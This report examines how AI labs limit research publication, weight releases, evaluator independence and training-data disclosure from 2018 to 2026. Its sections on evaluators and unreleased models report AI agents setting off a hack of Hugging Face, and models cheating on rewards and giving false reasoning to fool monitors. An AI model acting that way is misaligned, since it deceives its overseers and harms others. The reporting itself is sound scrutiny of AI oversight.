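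OpenAI's 2018 Charter gave only safety and security as reasons to publish less, and Sutskever was still making the safety argument in 2023. According to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely, and that open-sourcing makes no sense if AGI will be as powerful as OpenAI believes. He had made much the same argument to Musk in 2016. OpenAI therefore did not invent the argument to excuse a commercial decision, though by 2023 the argument also suited its business.

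### Publication rules at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally does not publish its capabilities work because it does not want to make AI capabilities advance faster. Withholding the work also protects Anthropic's products, and outsiders can't tell how much safety and commercial interests each influence the decision.

Google's rule on publishing research became known through a leak. The Washington Post's *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* (2023) reports that at a meeting that February, Jeff Dean, the longtime head of Google's AI research, told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the findings into products. Dean reportedly said that OpenAI kept up with Google by reading its papers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three months earlier and had built it on the transformer, which Google invented and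 published.

The account of Dean's announcement comes from two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. In the reply the newspaper printed, a Google spokesman described how Google reviews AI products before launch but neither confirmed nor denied the rule. Brian Kihoon Lee, a researcher Google had recently laid off, explained the logic under his own name. He wrote that publishing helps the whole field grow, but that a company facing fierce competition also cares how fast its competitors' share is growing.

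Many of Google's scientists had joined on the promise that they could take part in the wider research community, and some left over the new restrictions. Others feared that managers would use the extra approvals to suppress unwelcome findings. They saw a precedent in the dispute over a 2020 paper on the harms of large language models, whose co-authors included the two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team.

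Google merged its main AI research group with DeepMind in 2023, and two years later the Financial Times reported still tighter publication rules at the combined lab. The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The lab now held "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher who could not imagine DeepMind releasing the transformer papers today.

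A six-month delay gives a lab a real but limited advantage. If methods improve threefold a year, a lab six months ahead on every method can match a rival with 1.7 times its compute. If they improve tenfold, the factor is 3.2. An embargo covers only some of one lab's ideas, so its effect is smaller, and rivals may discover the same ideas before it ends.

Some of the reported decisions seem to have protected DeepMind's image or its relations with a competitor more than any trade secret. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports researchers' claims that the lab held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the lab blocked some papers altogether. If these claims are true, the lab not only delayed research but also gave readers of its published papers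 too favourable a picture of both companies' models.

According to the summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind defended the changes by arguing that researchers now learn early which work they can publish and waste less effort. It also said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. This defense does not contradict the complaints, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the most valuable ones.

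The embargo reportedly concerns generative AI, so it may not apply to a tool for biologists like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Outside critics may therefore have overstated how far the rules reach. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, for example, told The Next Web that it would be hard to imagine a project like AlphaFold being released so readily under the rules.

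Tech Brew's *Google’s AI godfathers are logging off* reports that Dean left Google in 2026 to start a company, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, stepped back from his role on the same day. It is unclear whether the publication rules will survive these changes. A few months earlier, Dean had said in an interview for Hemmadi's *AI sovereignty and talent wars won’t slow Google down, chief scientist says* (2025) that researchers were still collaborating across companies and borders.

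### System cards in place of research papers

While labs published less about how they built their models, they published more about how the models behave. A system card describes the tests a lab ran for harmful or unwanted behaviour and the safeguards it added in response. GPT-4's system card covers risks including bias, disinformation, privacy, cybersecurity and the spread of weapons, and describes how outside experts tried to provoke harmful answers. This information may be more useful than the number of layers in the model to someone deciding whether to use or regulate GPT-4. But the card does not explain how to build the model, and outsiders usually cannot repeat the tests on the versions the lab examined before release.

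The published information has also become harder to follow. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) notes that GPT-3 had one large research paper and GPT-4 one major report, but that readers have to piece together information about GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the GPT-5 models from system cards, launch posts and model pages.

A lab can easily postpone even this more limited disclosure, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google released the model in March 2025, it claimed that the model beat competitors on industry tests by "meaningful margins", but it published no model card, a shorter document about how a lab built and tested a model. DeepMind had included a model card for Chinchilla as an appendix to a full research paper. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at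 international summits.

Google published a simplified six-page card three weeks after the release. According to Fortune (2025), Google had promised at a 2024 summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to say whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes took part in testing. A group of British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust.

Google had called the first version a "preview". Promises of this kind have a weakness, because a company can call a release a preview and treat its report as due only when the final version appears. By then the public may have been using the model for weeks.

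### Control over evaluators' reports

Independent evaluators who examine a model inside a lab could tell outsiders some of what the lab doesn't publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI endorsed the evaluators' "editorial independence".

Both companies were privately asking for more control, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Two people familiar with the talks said that the labs feared for their trade secrets and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Proposed safeguards included having lab employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. One person's account suggests that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

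Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. This partly confirms the Reuters story, since a right to approve a report is a form of editorial control. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a lab stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent, which is firmer evidence than the anonymous accounts.

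The labs have a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets, but explaining a risk may require revealing them. For example, if a model cheats on tests because of how it was rewarded in training, an evaluator would have to describe the rewards to explain the cheating, and a competitor might learn something valuable from the description.

An investigation earlier in 2026 showed how a lab can influence a report without a formal veto. Agents running on OpenAI's models had set off a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, planned to investigate at OpenAI for two days but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

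OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from the two organisations' report. The organisations also edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. They acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped some of their decisions about what to write and redact. Evaluators who depend on a lab's permission have a reason to be tactful even when the lab doesn't demand it.

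There is no agreed standard for settling these disputes. More than 200 researchers signed a letter from evaluators that called for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. In September, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It includes independent evaluation but does not explain how it should work.

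### What the labs still publish

Some labs still publish detailed papers on large models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its V3 model had 671 billion parameters, of which it used 37 billion for each token, and that it had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula, applied to the active parameters, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The GPT-4 report doesn't include the figures needed for this calculation. DeepSeek also reported how much computing time it used, and later described how it trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, published a similarly detailed report on its Kimi K2 model in 2025, but neither company released its training text.

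These papers are evidence that a lab can train models at very large scale without becoming secretive. They are weaker evidence about what a market leader would do. A lab that is catching up can use a good paper to attract staff and customers, and has less of a lead to lose by publishing it.

American companies also publish some work on capabilities. Researchers at Meta took part in the 400,000-GPU-hour study of reinforcement learning, which included a complete recipe. OpenAI partly ended its silence about pretraining in 2026, when Pachocki released its models' losses but no compute figures.

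Labs have been more willing to publish safety research. Anthropic regularly publishes research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* describes how the two companies tested each other's models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well on some tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Both companies allowed a rival to publish unflattering results, whereas DeepMind has reportedly held back some papers containing such results.

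Safety results are usually easier to share than capability results because they do less to help a competitor build a better model. But the two can overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used on GPT-4, began partly as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. A lab that publishes safety work but withholds capability work must decide whether to publish research that serves both purposes.

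### Why conference papers became more open

AI research papers as a whole became more open while the leading labs became more secretive. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. It used a language model to check which of seven items that help others repeat an experiment, including code, data and hardware, each paper documented. The share of experimental papers with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share documenting at least five of the seven items rose from 8% to 43%.

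The team also estimated, without repeating any experiments, that 64% of the experimental papers from 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. They based this on an earlier study that had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of papers with only open data. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and 27% had only the data, so the estimate is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%.

Those success rates came from 7 papers with code and data and 15 with data alone. With 7 papers, the true rate behind the 86% could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 97%. The study also counted code as open if a paper mentioned a link to it, without checking that the link worked or the code was complete. The increase in sharing is therefore much better established than the level of reproducibility.

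Averages like these can improve because secretive authors stop submitting papers. Suppose a conference has 100 papers, of which 60 share code and data, and 10 of the other 40 come from frontier labs. If those labs stop submitting, the share rises from 60% to 67%, even though nobody has shared more. The five conferences also published about ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, more than 12,000 in all, so a few labs could withhold their most important methods without visibly affecting the averages.

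Company papers have become better documented. Academic papers did better on most measures until 2017, but since 2018 papers with at least one industry author have more often done better. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the work companies still submit may be essentially academic research, with code and data that no longer offer a competitive edge. This fits the accounts from Google, but the study did not break its results down by lab, so it can't show whether this was true of Google or OpenAI.

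The share of papers with an industry author has fallen since its peak between 2018 and 2021. Because the total number of papers grew quickly, this may not mean that companies published fewer. A yearly count of each lab's papers would be more informative, particularly if it separated work on capabilities from other research, but the available totals are too crude. Google Research listed nearly 500 studies since 2019 at the time of Dean's announcement, and OpenAI's archive listed 161 since 2016. These totals cover different periods, and neither shows a trend. They also count a minor paper the same as the one that introduced the transformer.

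Ordinary papers, even when they are open, also can't replace information about frontier models. When a method's advantage grows with scale, only a few companies can run the most important experiments, and they have the strongest reasons to withhold the results.

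## Who releases model weights, and who gets access at all

A lab that keeps its methods secret can still release a model's weights, and many users need only the weights. DeepMind did the reverse with Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues described the model in detail, but DeepMind never released it.

### What each kind of access allows

| Access | What a user can inspect | What a user can change and keep | What the developer still controls |
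|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open model | Weights, training data and training code | Everything, including the training process | Only future versions |
| Open weights, permissive licence | Weights and the model's inner workings | Can retrain the model, sell services based on it and keep a copy for good | Only future versions |
| Open weights, restricted licence | The same | Can retrain it and keep a copy, within the licence's limits | Some commercial uses, if it can enforce the licence |
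| Paid API | The model's answers | Can keep the answers, and sometimes pay for limited retraining | Price, filters, updates, bans and withdrawal |
| Chosen partners | Usually the model's answers | Whatever the contract allows | The same as with an API, and who gets in |
| Internal use only | Whatever the developer publishes | Nothing | Everything |

An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send text to a model on the developer's machines and receive the answer. The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and ban customers. People who download the weights can run the model without those filters, and with some further training they can often stop it from refusing harmful requests.

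An API can also give the developer data. The cloud company Vercel offers a version of a Meta model, *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, at a much lower price than the standard version, which has the same weights. In exchange, Meta may train on what customers send and receive. Meta gets no such data from people who run a model on their own computers.

A model can have a permissive licence without being fully open. The *OpenMDW License Agreement, version 1.0*, which AboutCode reproduces, allows free use of a model and any data, documentation and software that come with it. If the developer supplies only the weights, the licence gives users no right to the rest.

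### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It had warned that people could use the model to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text, according to The Blaze, a conservative news site. In February it released only a small version with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

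By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They had also found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's, at 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. Releasing the full model therefore added little risk. The absence of known misuse is weaker evidence that the original warning was wrong, because propaganda is hard to trace to a particular model and the delay may itself have prevented some harm.

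OpenAI never released GPT-3's weights. In June 2020 it offered the model through an API instead, saying that selling access would help pay for research, that the model was too expensive for most people to run themselves, and that OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. That September, Microsoft, already OpenAI's largest investor, obtained an exclusive licence to the underlying model, while everyone else could use only the API.

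Meta took the opposite course with its Llama models. In February 2023 it gave the first model only to approved researchers, but someone leaked the weights within about a week, and Meta had no way to recall them. That July it let anyone download Llama 2. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed a separate licence, which affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors, and Meta barred everyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models.

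Critics objected that these limits broke the accepted definition of open-source software. In an article from The Verge that SoylentNews reposted, Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's fundamental AI research, defended the limits as a balance between the benefits of sharing and the potential cost to Meta's business. She also said that Meta showed research to a smaller group first when it didn't know what harm the work could do.

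In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which it had trained using 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In a letter quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model". A company could therefore spend heavily on scale and still give away the weights, at least for a while.

Chinese developers soon took the lead in open weights. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. According to Exame's *Meta pode mudar de rota e abandonar código aberto* (2025), the release raised questions about other companies' closed strategies and the billions they were spending on the technology. By August, the computer scientist Andrew Ng was saying that the best closed models came from American labs and the best open ones mostly from China. Today Headline's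 *Meta changes course on open-source AI as China pushes ahead* links this to the fierce competition he saw among Chinese companies, several of which had just released new models within weeks of each other.

Shortly after R1 appeared, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that not all his colleagues agreed. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The two models had 117 billion and 21 billion parameters and came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Two days later OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-5 but did not release its weights.

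OpenAI could not recall gpt-oss after release, so it first trained a copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The copy did not reach the level OpenAI classes as high risk. This is a better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, since a malicious user could do the same training. However, the test can't rule out that someone will later find a more effective method.

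### Meta's change of course

Meta began to retreat from open weights after Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Critics alleged that the model's training data contained test answers, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta also delayed Behemoth, the largest model of that generation, after poor results in internal tests. Exame reports that by July, Meta's new AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and a few colleagues were discussing whether to abandon Behemoth and develop a closed model. Later that month, Zuckerberg said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025).

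In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights and offered it mainly inside its own apps. Fortune (2026) considered the model even more proprietary than those Meta's rivals sold. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that Wang gave a safety reason for withholding the weights. During development the model had set off internal alerts, including some about biological risks. Wang said Meta could reduce such risks in a product, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model".

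Four months later Meta resumed open releases with Muse Glimmer, a small model trained on the outputs of a larger one. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 "soon". Meta released them in October as Muse Spark Open, three days after announcing the more powerful Muse Wonder models, which it kept closed. The French company Mistral AI released its largest model two weeks later.

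| Model | Weights released | Parameters | Licence | Earlier promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | None, since the weights came with the announcement |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion, with 42 billion active per token | Meta's own | Made on 10 August and kept after nine weeks, with a modified model |
| Mistral Large 4 | 29 October 2026 | About 1 trillion, with 52 billion active | Modified MIT | Made on 6 October for the end of the month and kept |

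Before releasing Muse Spark 1.2, Meta added safety training to make the model harder to misuse when it runs without the protections of an online service, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, An 816-Billion-Parameter Open-Weight AI Model*. This partly addresses Wang's concern from April, but these accounts include no evidence from Meta that the training would withstand a determined attempt to remove it.

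The licences for both larger models protect the developer's sales. Any business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement with Meta before it can offer Muse Spark Open through an API, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. DeepSeek sets no such limit. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that anyone who wants to sell Large 4 as a service needs a commercial licence from Mistral. Mistral released its previous large model, Large 3, under Apache 2.0, which has no such restriction.

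xAI did something similar in 2025 when it released the weights of Grok 2.5 under a licence that one engineer described as having "anti-competitive terms", according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate*. Several Western companies have therefore kept publishing weights while reserving some of the business of selling access. These limits matter little to a researcher who wants to study the model, but a good deal to a cloud company that wants to compete with its maker.

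Hardware also limits access. Digital Trends' *Meta’s new AI model runs entirely offline* explains that compression reduces the language part of Muse Glimmer from about 64 GB to under 20 GB, so the model fits on one high-end gaming card. Muse Spark Open's 816 billion parameters take up about 408 GB even at 4 bits each. The model uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which reduces the calculation but not the storage, because the next token may need different ones. Meta and Apple adapted the model to run on two linked Mac Studio computers, and all of Mistral's examples for Large 4 use eight graphics chips.

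### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. Such an estimate uses a score that combines many benchmarks, like the one Ho, Denain and colleagues developed. The lag at a given score is the time between the first model to reach it and the first open-weight model to match it.

A developer can stay close behind the leader while spending less. By Scher's median estimate, the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 16-fold a year, or about 2.5-fold in four months. A developer four months behind could therefore match the leader's model with around 40% of the training compute the leader used, and perhaps less if it also trained on the leader's outputs.

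The average hides large differences between tasks. On one coding test, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 scored 85, but Muse Spark Open did better on a test of choosing and using software tools. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports these results from Meta's own table. A combined score can also overstate the ability of a model tuned to common benchmarks, as Rohin Shah argued about estimates of catch-up progress.

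The estimate also follows whichever open model is best at the time, so it does not describe every open developer. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* names Alibaba's Qwen, Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM as the models observers had considered the leaders. Meta claimed in October that Muse Spark Open was on a similar level. Mistral claimed the highest score of any Western open-weight model on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis, but acknowledged that Chinese models scored higher. A company that avoids Chinese models for legal or political reasons therefore faces a longer lag.

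Outsiders can compare only the models they can test, which is the biggest limitation in measuring how far open models trail closed ones. Suppose a lab finishes a model in January and uses it internally until releasing it in June, and an open model matches it in October. The public lag is four months, but the lab had the ability nine months before an open model did. As labs hold back more models, the public lag becomes a worse guide to how far ahead they are.

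### Why companies release weights, and why they stop

A company that gives away a model can gain when many people use it. When Meta released Llama 3.1, Amazon, Databricks and Nvidia launched services to help developers adapt it. Those developers' work made Llama more useful at little cost to Meta. Wang made a political version of this argument for Muse Spark Open. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that he expects open models to dominate and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States. He would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model.

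Companies that sell hardware can profit from open weights no matter who trains the model, because users need machines to run it. Nvidia organised an open letter asking the US government to protect open-weight models, according to Fast Feed's interview with Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, who signed it. Rombach argued that a general ban would harm transparency, safety and the speed of innovation. Nvidia may agree, but it would also lose customers if only a few companies could offer good models. Apple likewise got advertising for its computers when Meta adapted Muse Spark Open to run on them.

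Free weights can also hurt a rival that depends on selling access. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg pointed out that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving Llama away didn't undercut its revenue the way it would a closed developer's. Cheap Chinese models have had this effect on American labs, whether or not their makers intended it. iPress, a Ukrainian site relaying an April 2026 Bloomberg article, describes them as a threat to the prices OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

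Zuckerberg's reason for releasing weights stopped applying once Meta wanted paying customers for its models. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that Meta's new AI group gave priority to models the company could keep proprietary and charge for. Meta also expected its capital spending to rise from $72.2 billion in 2025 to between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026. Not all of that pays for training, but spending so much gives Meta more reason to seek revenue from its models.

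This commercial change probably explains Meta's retreat better than safety does. Safety concerns delayed the release of Muse Spark's weights but did not prevent it, and Meta has kept its strongest models closed throughout. Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for generally not opening Meta's most advanced technology.

The risk of copying is another reason to withhold weights. A rival can already distil a model through its API. OpenAI told Congress in February 2026 that it had detected sustained attempts from China and Russia to do this. According to the Bloomberg article, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun to share information on how to stop it. If a lab released the weights, it could not limit how many answers a rival collects, and the rival could skip distillation and adapt the model directly.

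Zuckerberg disagrees that such copying is harmful and defends the principle "that you can learn from anything you can observe" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He has an interest in this, since Meta was behind its rivals and had more to learn from their models than they had from Meta's. Llama 2's licence forbade using Meta's own model this way, but the terms for Muse Spark Open allow it.

Misuse is the most direct reason to withhold weights, because a developer cannot withdraw them after discovering a danger. Mistral accepted some of this risk with Large 4. It acknowledged that the model could make real cyberattacks easier, and reported that it refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about them. Mistral gives a specialised cybersecurity version only to selected partners. So even a company known for open weights may restrict the abilities it considers most dangerous.

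Meta has promised that its independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Outsiders could judge how much weight Meta gives to safety only if the company publishes the criteria and discloses which models fail them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Its security team had found that the model, when told to, could discover and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers found them. OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for selected partners at about the same time.

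The reason may also have been commercial. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and Anthropic was already struggling to meet demand for its existing models. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether talk of danger was a cover for a lack of compute or a new way to advertise power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected labs to keep their best models from the public for a combination of reasons, including compute, economics, competitive advantage and safety.

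The choice of partners is evidence for the safety reason. They included Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the non-profit Linux Foundation, which maintain or protect software that many others rely on. A company that only wanted to ration scarce chips could have raised the price or limited each customer's use, and would have had little reason to select customers by their role in computer security.

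The small number of partners is weaker evidence, because both explanations predict it. The explanations differ more in what should end the restriction. More chips would fix a compute shortage, but reducing the danger would require better safeguards or repaired software. If Anthropic had opened access as soon as it had spare chips, without changing the safeguards, that would have suggested a compute shortage was the main obstacle. Restricting access also made distillation harder, so the decision could serve Anthropic's commercial interests even if safety was the deciding reason.

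Restricting access to Mythos made Anthropic's claims about it harder to check. Bloomberg noted that early accounts of what the model could do came mostly from Anthropic and a few partners. When OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, outsiders could still study the smaller ones.

### Unreleased models in November 2026

By November 2026 some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models at all. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean muy peligrosos* (2026) reports that more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions spoke to Axios. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones and had not found reliable ways to control them. The models had become better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning. Some also showed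 less of their reasoning, or gave false reasoning that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

In response, the companies were considering whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some employees wanted to stop training new ones altogether. Another option, according to Business Today, was to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

These reasons concern control of the models, and accounts of the Axios report do not mention the cost of serving them. The sources are anonymous, however, and some feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. These employees seem to have expected commercial pressure to favour release. If the companies were using safety as an excuse to save compute, one would expect that pressure to favour withholding the models.

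OpenAI confirmed on 18 November that it holds back some models when it needs more time for safety work, and gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example. But it had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use the day before, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out, and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

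Keeping a model internal protects the public from some kinds of misuse but not from what the model does inside the lab. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back models even if doing so hurt the company. Axios linked the Hugging Face hack to unreleased models, which supports the warning.

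A lab can also keep a model off the market and use it for its own research. The research advantage partly makes up for the lost sales, and competitors and the public may not know how large it is. Zuckerberg, whose company also keeps its strongest models closed, has suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

Outsiders can sometimes check what an internal model produces. The mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude. The communities behind Lean, a program for checking proofs, and Mathlib, its library of mathematics, said they had verified the proof. They did not need access to the model, because a proof can be checked on its own. But outsiders cannot tell from the proof whether the model tried to deceive its monitors or how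 often it failed before it succeeded.

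## What the labs disclose about training data and compute

Even developers that release a model's weights rarely disclose its training data. The weights reveal the number of parameters, but they contain no readable list of training texts or count of training tokens. Outsiders therefore can't calculate training compute from the weights alone and depend on the developer for information about both data and compute.

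### From WebText to general phrases

In its 2019 paper on GPT-2, OpenAI described how it built WebText, the model's training dataset. Its researchers collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3, then removed duplicates and Wikipedia articles. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. OpenAI did not release WebText, but other researchers followed the same rule to build a public substitute, OpenWebText. Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's scaling result on two datasets, one of which was its successor, OpenWebText2. An outsider could therefore train something close to GPT-2, although OpenAI did not state the training compute in the paper.

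The GPT-3 paper gave the training compute, along with the size and share of each text source. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama model was more specific about its sources.

| Source | GPT-3 (2020) | First Llama model (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| General web crawls | 60% | 82% |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 22% | None listed |
| Books | 16%, from Books1 and Books2 | 4.5%, from Project Gutenberg and Books3 |
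| Wikipedia | 3% | 4.5% |
| Computer code from GitHub | None listed | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers | None listed | 2.5% |
| Stack Exchange questions and answers | None listed | 2% |

The GPT-3 paper describes its web filtering in enough detail to imitate, but it doesn't identify the datasets it calls Books1 and Books2, so readers could not obtain them. Readers of the Llama paper could find every source, and within two months a group led by the company Together had used Meta's description to publish RedPajama, a copy of the training data with about 1.2 trillion tokens.

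RedPajama is no longer a complete copy because its developers withdrew the books section. The host of Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books from a pirate library, also took it down after complaints from rights holders. So even a full description of the data doesn't guarantee that others can lawfully rebuild it.

Later reports gave categories of training data instead of specific sources. Meta's July 2023 Llama 2 paper described "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The 2024 Llama 3 paper reported that about half of the tokens were general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages, but it did not identify the websites or books. Meta still published the training compute for both generations.

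Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, released in May 2025, gave still less detail. It listed public information from the internet, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had agreed to its use, and text that Anthropic had generated, but not the size or share of each source. The list could describe almost any frontier model and is too general for anyone to rebuild the training set from it.

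### What naming a source can cost

When a lab publishes its training data mixture, it saves rivals the money they would have spent training many models to find out how much code or web text to include. RedPajama, an open dataset that follows the mixture described in the LLaMA paper, was released in April 2023, less than two months after the paper.

Naming a data source can also help people sue the lab. In July 2023, authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman sued Meta for training Llama on their books. Their complaint quoted the passage in the Llama paper that named Books3. Meta published the Llama 2 paper, which was vaguer about its data, eleven days later. This suit alone is unlikely to have caused the vaguer disclosure, but copyright owners had already sued other AI companies.

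The case depended on fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria found Meta's use highly transformative, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had no evidence of it, and he ruled for Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). His decision covers thirteen authors and the evidence they presented, so other authors with better evidence of lost sales could still win.

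*Kadrey* continues over how Meta obtained the books. Meta used BitTorrent, whose users normally upload pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The authors suing Meta claim that it thereby distributed pirated books, and Meta replies that any uploading was part of a fair use. The plaintiffs in this and two related cases asked OpenAI and Anthropic to reveal how they had used BitTorrent, but a magistrate judge refused, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. In June 2026, Meta opposed the authors' request for an early appeal of the fair-use ruling, as Weld (2026) reports in *Meta Fights Authors' Bid For Quick Appeal In AI Training Case*.

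*Bartz v. Anthropic* was much more expensive for the company. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, cut off the bindings and scan the pages. But he rejected the fair-use defence for downloading pirated books and keeping them in a permanent library. The library held more than 7 million pirated books, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

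Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) puts the number of eligible works at about 482,000, which comes to roughly $3,000 each before fees. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so a jury could in principle have awarded about $72 billion for these works alone.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the official settlement website, the first payments were expected in the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each award. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. The agreement does not cover works missing from the approved list, future conduct or anything Claude writes. About 350 authors and publishers opted out, and some have filed their own suits. Music publishers are separately seeking $3 billion, according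 to Thubron in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts because no appeals court will review it in this case.

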